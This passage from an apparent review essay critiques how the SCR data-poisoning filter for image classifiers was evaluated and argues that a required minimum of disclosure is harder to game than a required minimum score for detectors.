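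A ticked checklist item can conceal a lot, even in a careful paper. One example is *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a recent filter from a different group than the one that retested model detectors. *SCR* approximates each training image's internal representation with a mixture of 30 clean images from the same class, then looks for a leftover difference that many images in a class share. On each of three datasets, it caught more than 99.5% of the poison on average and flagged fewer than 2% of clean images. The evaluation covers twelve dirty-label and clean-label attacks, an adaptive attack, eight rival methods and unpoisoned data, with ten runs per setting.

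Several of those ticks need a second look:

- **Clean control.** SCR flagged nothing in unpoisoned versions of the three datasets. It decides which classes are suspicious by comparing them with the other classes in the same dataset, so their verdicts are not independent. If all 310 classes were independent, the upper limit on the false positive rate would be about 1% per class. If each dataset counts as one test, the limit is 63% per dataset.
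- **Repeated runs.** The paper reports only averages because the variation was small, so readers cannot check how small.
- **Range of attacks.** The main comparison includes only attacks that worked on more than 80% of triggered images. This excluded three of the four clean-label attacks on the two datasets with more classes.
- **Fair comparison.** Every method that needs clean images received 30 per class. On CIFAR-10, Confusion Training therefore had 300 instead of its usual 2,000, which may be why it missed all the poison from two of the twelve attacks there.

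The main text also gives no running time, and all four networks are older convolutional designs. These gaps don't show that SCR is a poor filter, and its evaluation is better than most. But a table of ticks would give the same mark to a clean control with a limit of 1% and one with a limit of 63%.

### A short minimum or a long ideal

The case for a short required list is that everyone could follow it and readers could compare the results. Arp and colleagues asked researchers whose papers they had reviewed which pitfalls were easy to avoid. Of those who replied, 62% said this of using unsuitable performance measures, 62% of choosing settings with the help of the test data, and 46% of ignoring base rates. Respondents thought the other pitfalls took more effort to avoid. Some of the most useful items are therefore also among the easiest to follow, and a reviewer could reasonably insist on them.

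The argument against setting a minimum is that it can become a target. Tajalli and colleagues note that attackers can optimise against any fixed benchmark, and developers could similarly tune their detectors to a fixed set of attacks. A short list also suits some detectors better than others, which is one reason Carlini and colleagues told readers not to use theirs to decide whether an evaluation was sufficient.

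These objections are much stronger against a minimum score than against minimum disclosure. Requiring detectors to reach an AUROC of 0.95 would encourage developers to find an easy test. It would be harder to game a rule that they report how many clean units they tested and how they chose the threshold, because readers could see from the answers that a test was easy. Longer lists would still be useful for planning experiments and finding what an evaluation has overlooked.

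It is unclear whether any standards body, such as NIST or the International Organization for Standardization, had set a minimum for poisoning detectors by late 2026. The last recommendation in the November 2025 survey by Abad and colleagues was to define a standard protocol, which suggests that they knew of none. In October 2026 Tajalli and colleagues proposed their own reporting template for attacks. NIST set numerical targets in TrojAI, but these were goals for teams in a research programme, and companies selling detectors do not have to meet them.
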